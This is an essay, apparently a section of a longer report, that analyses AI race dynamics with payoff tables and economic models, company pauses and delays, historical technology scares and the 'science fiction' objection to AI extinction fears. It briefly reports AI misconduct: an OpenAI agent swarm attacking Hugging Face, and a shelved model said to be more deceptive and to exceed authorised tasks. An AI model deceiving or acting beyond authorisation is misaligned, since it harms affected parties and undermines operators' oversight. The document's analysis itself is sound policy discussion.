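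Whether two companies earn more by racing than by both going slowly depends on the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two careful players earn 59 points each over a whole race. Two reckless players earn 68 each if they avoid losing everything, so recklessness earns both players more points on average until the chance of losing everything passes about 13 percent. People who think the danger is imaginary would therefore say that no dilemma exists, because two racing companies earn more than two slow ones.

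Sacks accepts for the sake of argument that the danger is real, but in effect disputes two other numbers. The 0 for slowing down alone would be higher for a company with a large lead, because it could slow down for a while and still be first. Liability would lower the 4 for racing alone, since the extra sales would come with lawsuits. The next table shows what happens if one or both change to 2.5.

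| Payoff for slowing while the rival races | Payoff for racing while the rival slows | Best choice if the rival slows | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Race | Race |
| 2.5 | 4 | Race | Slow |
| 0 | 2.5 | Slow | Race |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Slow | Slow |

Sacks's argument depends on two changes, because slowing is the better choice in both cases only if the payoff of 0 rises above 2 and the payoff of 4 falls below 3.

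If only the payoff for racing while OpenAI slows down falls, from 4 to 2.5, Anthropic's best choice depends on the probability p it assigns to OpenAI slowing down. Slowing then has an expected payoff of 3p, and racing has one of 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so Anthropic should slow only if p is above 0.8. Anthropic describes itself as being in this position. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at the frontier verifiably did the same.

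### Where the two numbers stand

The duopoly supports Sacks's argument less than he suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI may be far ahead of everyone else, but they are close to each other. They could slow down together and keep their lead, but if only one slowed down, the other would probably take its customers. The company that slowed down would also suffer if the other kept racing and caused a catastrophe.

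Sacks's argument about liability is stronger than the table suggests. A company can face lawsuits whether or not its rival races, so liability should lower both the 4 and the 2. If it reduces a racing company's payoff by 1.5 in both cases, the 4 becomes 2.5 and the 2 becomes 0.5. Slowing alone is then the better choice if its payoff is even slightly above 0.5, and a modest lead might be worth that much.

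Liability works worst for the largest disasters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that private liability could deter a race to AGI if it were large enough, and that it could work even against an existential disaster, although nobody could collect the damages afterwards. But a company can't pay more than everything it owns, so a firm worth $2 trillion has no more to lose from a disaster that kills everyone than from one that costs $2 trillion. The New Indian Express points out a gap in the market discipline Sacks describes, too. OpenAI's swarm attacked a company that wasn't its customer, and customers have little reason to leave a supplier whose software harms somebody else.

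### When a leader gains by slowing down

In the simple game, each company chooses once, but real companies can speed up or slow down at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this situation with two firms that care only about their own profits. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 0 is no progress and 1 is as fast as a racing firm. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good.

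The outcome depends on three other numbers: α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own AI improves; β, the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's AI improves; and λ, which is roughly the average risk of disaster per unit of time during a race.

| Risk of disaster | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and a lasting joint slowdown falls apart |
| λ between the two limits | They race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
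| λ above (1 − g)α | A joint slowdown is stable, and a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival races |

The upper limit is the growth in profit that a leader gives up by keeping pace with safety instead of racing. If the risk it avoids is larger than that, the leader earns more by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9, just below the upper limit. A leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then races again, earns about 1.5 percent less than one that races from the start.

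These numbers are illustrative, but they support the sceptics in one respect, since a leader may lose very little by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they also counted the harm to everyone else. A chief executive who believes what Amodei says he believes should therefore slow down sooner than the firms in the model do. But slowing down alone makes the world safer only until the rival catches up.

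The model also gives a good reason for Amodei's first step. If firms can hide new AI systems for a while before releasing them, one can build a lead before the other notices, and at moderate levels of risk a long enough delay makes the slowdown fail. Evaluators with access to unreleased systems would shorten that delay. Companies may not be able to slow down together without this monitoring, though Infobae is right that being monitored is not the same as slowing down.

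None of this shows that Amodei is sincere, because a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma and one that wanted a cartel would both ask the government to impose the same limits on everyone. Il Foglio describes his plan as a textbook case of raising rivals' costs, since a limit that Anthropic imposes on itself becomes an advantage only when the state imposes it on competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name".

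### The same game between countries

Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the race as a game between two states and finds that racing is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly level. When the gap is large, the leader may be secure enough to pause while the other state races to overtake it. If both states are sufficiently afraid of losing control of AI, pausing is in each one's own interest. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

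The New Indian Express thinks Amodei's plan assumes a leader that pauses while its rival races, since he wants American companies to slow down while export controls deny China advanced chips. In the model, the lagging state stops racing when its fear of catastrophe grows, and a chip shortage doesn't increase that fear. The newspaper complains that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information about incidents with Beijing. But a chip shortage could keep China far enough behind to make an American slowdown less risky, which is Amodei's aim.

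### What the companies gave up

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's conditions for training and releasing models, used to require a temporary pause in training if safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment to slow down alone. It wrote in the new policy that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

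Kaplan was describing the bottom right corner of the first table. The commercial explanation is almost the same, since a company that pauses loses customers. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Kaplan's explanation, however, was about competitors.

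Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, argued for the change because he thought such specific commitments had been a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change openly, but says people had relied on its promises and breaking them makes later coordination harder. The game is consistent with his point about coordination, because OpenAI would have to be 80 percent sure that Anthropic will slow down, and a company that has withdrawn one promise to pause is harder to believe the next time.

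The main examples of companies slowing down alone are delayed releases. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its model Mythos Preview from the general public because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but it also got important customers to try a product that nobody else could buy. Jensen Huang told a conference in September that AI companies stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to The Indian Express. But Anthropic didn't invent this problem. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Also in June, Anthropic released a model of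 the same class to everyone, with added safeguards.

OpenAI had more problems to fix. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and in mid-September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and cited a *Wall Street Journal* account that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Sacks's explanation fits this case well. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want one that lies or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if nobody there worried about extinction.

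Anthropic released its new flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9th, ten days before the company's flotation, and OpenAI followed with its own, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the middle of the month. The releases don't contradict Amodei's essay, in which he says that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress. But a new flagship is also useful to show investors just before a share sale.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than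 100 others. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models.

This delay is the best evidence that Anthropic will slow down alone, because no rival had agreed to match it and no incident had forced it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But Anthropic presented its voluntary measures as experiments and did not commit to them permanently. It could keep selling its current models during the delay, and small-scale research continued. Protecting the weights also protects the company's most valuable property from theft. Even the essay had some advertising value, since Amodei mentioned that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

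The delays were all short. The restriction on Mythos-class models lasted about two months, OpenAI's training pause lasted a little over two weeks, and Anthropic's delay will last about six weeks if pretraining starts in January. So Sacks was right that companies can slow down without permission, at least for weeks. But Amodei wants an extra year or two, and nobody has shown that a company could take that much time alone and stay at the frontier.

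### Conduct that would separate sincerity from strategy

Anthropic says it will postpone pretraining again in January if its safety and security haven't improved enough. That will be an early test of whether it cares mainly about appearances. It could publish the standard in advance and let its embedded evaluators decide whether Anthropic has met it. A company concerned mainly with appearances would keep the standard vague and start on time. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but doesn't explain how he would know.

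Restraint that the public can't see is better evidence of a company's sincerity than a delayed release, which makes headlines. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model this way, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. The dilemma could explain why its wait is shorter, since a longer one would help rivals that didn't match it. But if Anthropic is sincere, it would immediately agree to wait 60 days if OpenAI offered to do the same and let evaluators check.

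Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies are withholding trade secrets or embarrassing findings, so the companies could let somebody independent decide what the evaluators may not see.

The details of an antitrust waiver would also be evidence of the companies' motives. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies suspect it would strengthen the largest firms. Companies that want only to slow down together could accept a waiver limited to safety tests and the timing of training runs, with officials present and smaller competitors allowed to attend. They would not need to discuss prices or customers. Sacks's suspicion about liability is just as easy to check. Amodei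 wrote in his second essay that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, so a request from Anthropic's lobbyists for that protection would be strong evidence against him.

A joint slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead when it begins, because the leader becomes harder to overtake. Anthropic would be more convincing if it still wanted to slow down after OpenAI had passed it. Its comment after the White House accord in September that "you can't do safety from second place" suggests that it might not. The comment appears in a list of complaints that Nathan Calvin put to Amodei, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

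## What earlier technology scares show

Other companies backed limits on their own products before Anthropic did. DuPont eventually supported limits on the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and Philip Morris supported a law regulating cigarettes. People who call the fear of AI a scare prefer other comparisons, such as the alarm over comic books in the 1950s. Each comparison raises the questions of whether the danger was real and whether anyone who spread or backed the fear stood to gain.

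| | Somebody behind the fear stood to gain | Nobody behind the fear stood to gain much |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real, at least in part | High-voltage current, CFCs, cigarettes, encryption | Lead in petrol, asbestos |
| The danger was small or imaginary | Margarine, comic books | Gene splicing |

The top left cell contains fears that were true even though someone had a motive for frightening people, so such a motive doesn't prove that a fear is false. The number of cases in each cell doesn't show how common each combination is, because these are famous examples and not a random sample.

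### Margarine

The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès patented margarine, made from beef fat, in 1869 after his government asked for a cheap substitute for butter. American dairy farmers couldn't match the price, and their allies told the public that manufacturers used diseased cattle and dead horses. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged every manufacturer $600 a year for a licence. Some states made producers dye it pink, until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1898. Congress raised the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents in 1902. It repealed the federal taxes in 1950, but Wisconsin, a dairy state, banned yellow margarine until 1967. Yee (2016), in *Hate Excessive Consumer Regulations and Lobbying?*, calls the dispute a gateway to federal product standards.

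The farmers' one fair complaint was that some shops sold margarine as butter, which honest labels would have solved. Margarine did turn out to be bad for people, but the dairy lobby deserves no credit for warning about it, because nobody in 1886 gave the reason it did. Manufacturers later switched to hydrogenated vegetable oils, which contain trans fats, and in the 1990s researchers linked these fats to heart disease.

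### Edison and alternating current

Thomas Edison's companies had sold electric light since 1882 using direct current, which they could send only about a mile at a reasonable cost. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling alternating current, which can be sent much further because transformers can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for use. Two years later an engineer named Harold Brown called alternating current "damnable" in a letter to a New York newspaper. He asked the city to limit it to 300 volts, which would have removed its main advantage.

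Brown killed dogs, calves and a horse with alternating current at Edison's laboratory in front of reporters. He also helped get Westinghouse generators for the first electric chair, which New York State used in August 1890. By then a newspaper had published letters stolen from Brown's office, which showed that he had been working with Edison's company.

High-voltage wires really were dangerous. In October 1889 a repairman died on the wires above a Manhattan street while a lunchtime crowd watched, and the city soon began cutting down unsafe lines. But Edison wanted a voltage limit that would cripple his rival, even though insulation and buried cables could have dealt with most of the danger. In 1892 his company merged with a maker of alternating-current equipment to form General Electric, and alternating current became the standard.

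Edison's case is the best historical parallel for the charge against Anthropic, because he led a young industry and used a real danger against a competitor. An important difference is that Edison told people his own system was safe, while Amodei says frontier models, including Anthropic's, are dangerous.

### Comic books

In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which argued that comic books helped turn children into delinquents. A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings that spring. Senator Estes Kefauver asked the publisher William Gaines whether a cover showing a severed head was in good taste, and Gaines said it was, for a horror comic.

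The publishers then set up their own censor, the Comics Code Authority. Its code banned vampires and zombies from stories and the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, which destroyed most of Gaines's business. John Goldwater led the association that ran the code. His company published the *Archie* comics about teenagers, so the rules cost him almost nothing.

Wertham's evidence was bad. Carol Tilley, who later compared his notes with his book, found that he had altered and exaggerated his cases. Orben (2020) writes in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that youth violence remained a problem after the horror comics disappeared. Orben also writes that Kefauver made his name through the investigation and went on to run for president. That account is doubtful, since he was already famous for his hearings on organised crime and had run for president in 1952.

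### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and splice them into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter that asked laboratories everywhere to stop certain kinds of gene splicing until somebody had assessed the risk.

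About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most gene-splicing work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to leave the most dangerous ones alone. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. Laboratories then did far more gene splicing under the looser rules without causing the feared epidemic, which is good evidence that the original danger was small.

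The organisers delayed their own experiments, so it is hard to accuse them of profiting. They may have benefited less directly by avoiding legislation, since Congress considered several bills on the subject in the following years and passed none. One signatory, Herbert Boyer, made his fortune from the technique rather than from fear of it, after co-founding Genentech in 1976.

Supporters of an AI slowdown like this precedent because the pause held. But it was much easier to keep than a pause between Anthropic and OpenAI would be, because the laboratories had no customers to lose and one funder could enforce the rules by withholding grants.

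### DuPont and Philip Morris

CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. Histories often quote DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975. In advertisements that year, the company promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

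British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont supported an international limit on CFCs, and a year later governments agreed on one in the Montreal Protocol. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making the gases. It had good commercial reasons. DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes, but they cost more, so customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. Historians disagree about how much these reasons mattered compared with the new evidence. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

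DuPont had also objected that if it alone gave up CFCs, foreign producers would take its customers. Kaplan made a similar argument when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. DuPont's actions once there was an international agreement were consistent with its objection.

Philip Morris is a less flattering comparison. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris's parent company supported the law, while its main competitors opposed it and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand. The law restricted advertising, and such restrictions hurt little-known brands more than well-known ones. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market, but later ones needed the agency's permission. Yandle advised people to look for rules like this, which treat newcomers more strictly than existing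 firms.

Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, and Philip Morris's support for the law was not evidence that cigarettes were harmless. The company's motive was a good reason to read the clauses on new products carefully, and a similar motive would be an equally good reason to read Anthropic's draft bill carefully.

### Encryption and fear of crime

Governments can also gain from fear. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls but leave a copy of each key with the government, so that investigators with legal authority could listen. Officials warned that drug dealers, terrorists and other criminals would otherwise escape wiretaps. The government also classed strong encryption software as a munition under export rules. It investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his free encryption program spread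 abroad.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could defeat the part of the government's Clipper encryption chip that gave investigators access. Hardly anybody bought the chip, and in 2000 the government lifted most of its export limits on encryption. American courts began counting wiretaps that encountered encryption in 2001. They didn't record a case in which encryption kept investigators from understanding what they had intercepted until 2012. Encrypted phones have since become a more serious obstacle for the police, so the officials' fear of encryption had some basis.

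This case supports Howard and Thiel's worry that fear of software leads governments to demand access to private computers. It also shows that these demands can fail. Companies wanted to sell secure products, online shops needed encryption to take card payments, and civil liberties groups fought the plan in public.

### When industry cries scare

In the debate over leaded petrol, the people with money at stake wanted to reassure the public. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run better. Many experts warned at a one-day hearing in 1925 that it would damage people's health, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The companies chose lead even though an alcohol additive worked just as well and experts considered it cleaner.

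For several decades almost all the research on leaded petrol came from the industry or from scientists it paid, who said the amount of lead in people's bodies was normal. In the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that the amount was hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. At the peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe. When governments phased it out, the lead in children's blood quickly fell.

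The asbestos industry kept quiet about the danger of its product for as long as it could. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote to an executive at another that the less said about asbestos, the better off they were. Once the danger was well known, critics of regulation called the removal of asbestos from schools an overreaction to an unfounded scare.

Some companies prepare this accusation in advance. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite leaked documents showing that some firms recruited respected scientists, media experts and politicians to call on whenever somebody linked a product to a hazard. These people would deny the risk or stress its uncertainty, whether or not the risk was real. Companies that would lose money from a slowdown in AI, such as Nvidia, have the same incentive.

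### Three theories of technology scares

Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, gave the critics of AI alarm much of their vocabulary. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines a technopanic as an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology, especially one that young people use. A technopanic relies on threat inflation, which means making a danger sound larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would.

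Thierer gives several reasons why technology scares happen so often. Bad news attracts attention, and parents forget that they survived the media their own parents feared. People also expect films, songs and games to influence others more than themselves. Some companies also stand to profit. During an alarm about sexual predators on social networks, companies that sold age-checking software urged lawmakers to make such checks compulsory. Thierer calls the result a fear cycle, in which journalists, campaigners, politicians and researchers reinforce one another, often without meaning to. He would rather have people adapt through education and experience than have governments restrict a technology in advance.

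In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the term "technopanic" to AI and call 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for such panics. By using the term, they assume what they need to prove. Nobody can know that a fear exceeds what a disinterested analysis would support until someone has done the analysis, and analysts disagree about AI. The assumption is risky, as one of Thierer's earlier examples shows. In 2013 he treated warnings of catastrophic cyberattacks as threat inflation. Four years later a single piece of malware, NotPetya, cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion, a large loss even though it fell far short of the "digital Pearl Harbor" some people had predicted.

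Much of the theory also fits fear of extinction badly. Most technopanics are about children, and the adults who spread them think they are immune themselves. Hinton and Coxon think AI could kill them along with everybody else. Worries about what chatbots do to teenagers look much more like the pattern. That doesn't make those worries false, but anyone who uses the history of technopanics against fear of extinction should apply it at least as strictly to worries about teenagers.

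Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages. First, people become alarmed about a new technology. Politicians then win credit by taking up the issue, but leave the search for answers to scientists. The scientists start again from nothing, because they have no theory from the last technology they can reuse. Before they finish, a newer technology appears and people become alarmed about that instead.

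Her main example is radio. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared them to alcoholics. Parents today would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones.

Orben argues that good evidence on such fears arrives too late to be useful, not that the fears are always wrong. She cites the philosopher David Collingridge, who observed that by the time a technology's harm becomes obvious, society depends on it so heavily that controlling it is slow and expensive. On that view, any policy on a new technology, including waiting, is partly a gamble. She also doubts that governments can learn much from past technologies, because the next one may be too different.

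In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Harvard innovation scholar Calestous Juma (2016) argues that people present disputes over technology as disputes about morals, health or the environment when deeper economic interests are also involved. The book's nine cases include coffee, the printing of the Koran, margarine, farm machinery, alternating current, mechanical refrigeration, recorded music and genetically modified salmon (Bates, 2016). According to the science academy TWAS, mechanical refrigeration alarmed the companies that sold natural ice and started a debate over whether the new machines were safe. A review for the Cato Institute stresses how often established firms turned to politics when a new rival threatened their profits.

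Besides greed, Juma documents psychological causes, according to the Technology Liberation Front (2016). These include people's preference for the way things are and their tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

Juma's theory predicts that people who sell the old product will spread fear of the new one. For AI, those sellers would be publishers, illustrators, call-centre firms and software companies whose customers might switch. Some of them do campaign against AI, mostly over copyright and jobs. But Amodei and Altman sell the new product, so Juma's usual explanation doesn't fit them. Anyone who accuses them of spreading fear to protect their business needs a different explanation, in which the leaders of a new industry fear the firms behind them, as Edison feared Westinghouse.

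### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Stories about margarine and lead can't show how often alarms turn out to be false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count false alarms in a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, which builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The 2007 paper collected 88 alleged false alarms about health or the environment by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts. Most of the cases came from a handful of books by critics of regulation.

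An alarm counted as false under their definition only if a government had acted on the fear and later science had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected danger didn't exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
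| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in preserved meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The false alarms were irradiated food, a disease of maize, swine flu and saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. The swine flu alarm did the most harm. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but some 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme because a rare nerve disease was more common among the vaccinated. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease, six of them fatal.

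Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But they fault the process, in which the committee never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer. A government could take a similar middle course on AI by preparing the power to stop a dangerous model and using it only when evaluators find specific warning signs.

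The chapter concludes that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is a poor reason to avoid precautions. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox, an expert on risk analysis, argues that the earlier study on which the chapter rests counts risks as real even when nobody has demonstrated any harm. For example, he says it treats uncertain statistical associations as proven causes and regulators' cautious assumptions as measurements. Such criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many.

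In an opinion piece on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance objects to the review's definition. It says a scare campaign can do damage without any new law, as when frightened parents refused the MMR vaccine. This is a good objection. The definition suits the review's question of whether governments regulate too much, but people who invoke past scares against AI are asking whether the fears were true.

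The share of alarms that were false depends heavily on how you count. By the strict definition, 4 of 88 were false, or about 5 percent. If you count only the real risks, the false alarms and the unregulated alarms, and assume the unregulated ones were all false, the share is 15 of 43, or 35 percent. If you also count every undecided case as false, it rises to 47 of 75, or 63 percent. Even 35 percent is probably too high, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

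These figures don't apply to alarms in general, because the cases came from lists of supposed false alarms. A random sample would include many warnings that nobody disputes. The review is more useful for judging the lists, in which critics of regulation had chosen their best examples of needless fear. Hansen and Tickner judged that nearly a third of those dangers were real.

### Harms that people averted

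A list of past panics also misleads because a true warning looks false later if people acted on it and prevented the disaster. Suppose experts raise 100 alarms, 40 of them true, and people prevent the harm in 30 of those 40. Someone who looks back will see 90 alarms with no disaster and conclude that 90 percent were false, when only 60 percent were.

The year-2000 computer bug is the standard example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so in 2000 a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Experts warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control might fail. By an official estimate, American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

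Sceptics say that most of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted, and that consultants who were paid to fix it had a strong incentive to exaggerate it. They note that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less and had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers, started later with better tools, and used foreign software that others had already repaired. They also point to failures where the repairs were incomplete. In Sheffield, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

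To settle the dispute, someone would have to compare similar organisations that did and didn't make repairs. Many small American businesses did nothing and had few problems, which suggests that firms like these often didn't need the repairs. But people had most feared failures at large banks and telephone companies, and nearly all of those repaired their systems, so there is nothing to compare them with.

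The same quarrel would follow a successful slowdown in AI. If companies spent two extra years on safety and no disaster came, Trump could say that the danger had been a hoax, and Amodei could say that the slowdown had worked. Evaluators could make the dispute easier to settle by writing down in advance what they expect to go wrong in models built without the safety work, then testing such models in isolation.

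### What a base rate can tell us about AI

A base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way, is a sensible place to start when you know little about a new case. But it is hard to decide which past cases are similar. Fears about new media, such as novels, radio and comics, have mostly been exaggerated, while fears about chemicals have often been justified. AI systems write stories for children and also break into computer networks, so neither group is an obvious match.

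Alarms raised by the people building a technology might be a closer match for fears about AI. The two best-known cases turned out differently, and two are too few to establish a base rate. The biologists at Asilomar feared an epidemic that never came, while some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb correctly warned of an arms race.

No technology has yet caused human extinction. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has failed to happen in n trials, and you know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Counting 50 major technologies gives a chance of 1 in 52, or about 2 percent, that the next one causes extinction, while counting 1,000 gives about 0.1 percent. Nobody can say which count is right, since electricity could be counted as one technology or several hundred. The rule also treats every technology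 as equally dangerous, although hardly anyone thought that some of them, such as the bicycle, could cause extinction.

The failure of past predictions of the end of the world is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to check a prediction that came true. This doesn't make the next prediction any more likely to be right. People do survive smaller disasters and record them, so the history of industrial accidents and epidemics is a better guide to what careless development can do.

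A base rate also can't settle how much caution is reasonable, because that depends on how much would be lost if the warning were right. If only one alarm in twenty were true, most people could safely ignore a warning about comic books, but few would board an aircraft with a one in twenty chance of crashing. To dismiss the fear of extinction on historical grounds, a critic would need a base rate far below 5 percent, and the cases that historians have collected are too few and too selectively chosen to establish one.

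## What the charge of science fiction proves

People who call the fear of extinction from AI science fiction may mean that novelists had the idea first, that the public believes it because of films, that it describes machines nobody has built, or that it is too strange to take seriously. These are separate arguments, and some are much better than others.

### Novelists had the idea first

Stories about intelligent machines are much older than AI. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, traces them back to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden servants that can think and speak. Philip Ball's essay for Prospect lists more recent predecessors of the Terminator, including Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which workers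 made on an assembly line rebel and wipe out humanity. Scientists knew some of these stories. When Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control, he mentioned *Erewhon* in the same sentence.

So the fear did not come from pure reasoning, but an idea's first appearance in a novel is almost no evidence for or against it. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one, and the physicist Leo Szilard had read that novel when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Wells also wrote about a time machine and an invasion from Mars, and neither has become real.

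### Reasoning from stories

Ball thinks the AI industry took advantage of these stories to prepare the public to believe its warnings. If he is right, widespread fear of AI is poor evidence of danger, because people would be afraid even if AI were safe. That is a fair reason to discount opinion polls, but not arguments or test results, which anyone can examine directly.

The best-known warning against learning about AI from films comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most afraid of AI. He complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI. He had coined the term for this mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence*.

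Yudkowsky's main objection is that a novelist can't write "I don't know". A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details, and each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If a plot has ten details, each with an independent 50% chance of coming true, the whole plot has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A critic who shows that this plot won't happen has ruled out less than a thousandth of the possibilities, and the rest may still include disaster.

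He also puts the point in terms of bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. A claim as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* might start with odds of 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, and another seven bits make them 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed to single out that possibility from the others, and someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has singled it out without that evidence.

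Films may also make people fear AI too little. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct wouldn't be much fun to watch. Screenwriters need a long fight that the heroes can win, so viewers learn to expect marching robots and plenty of warning.

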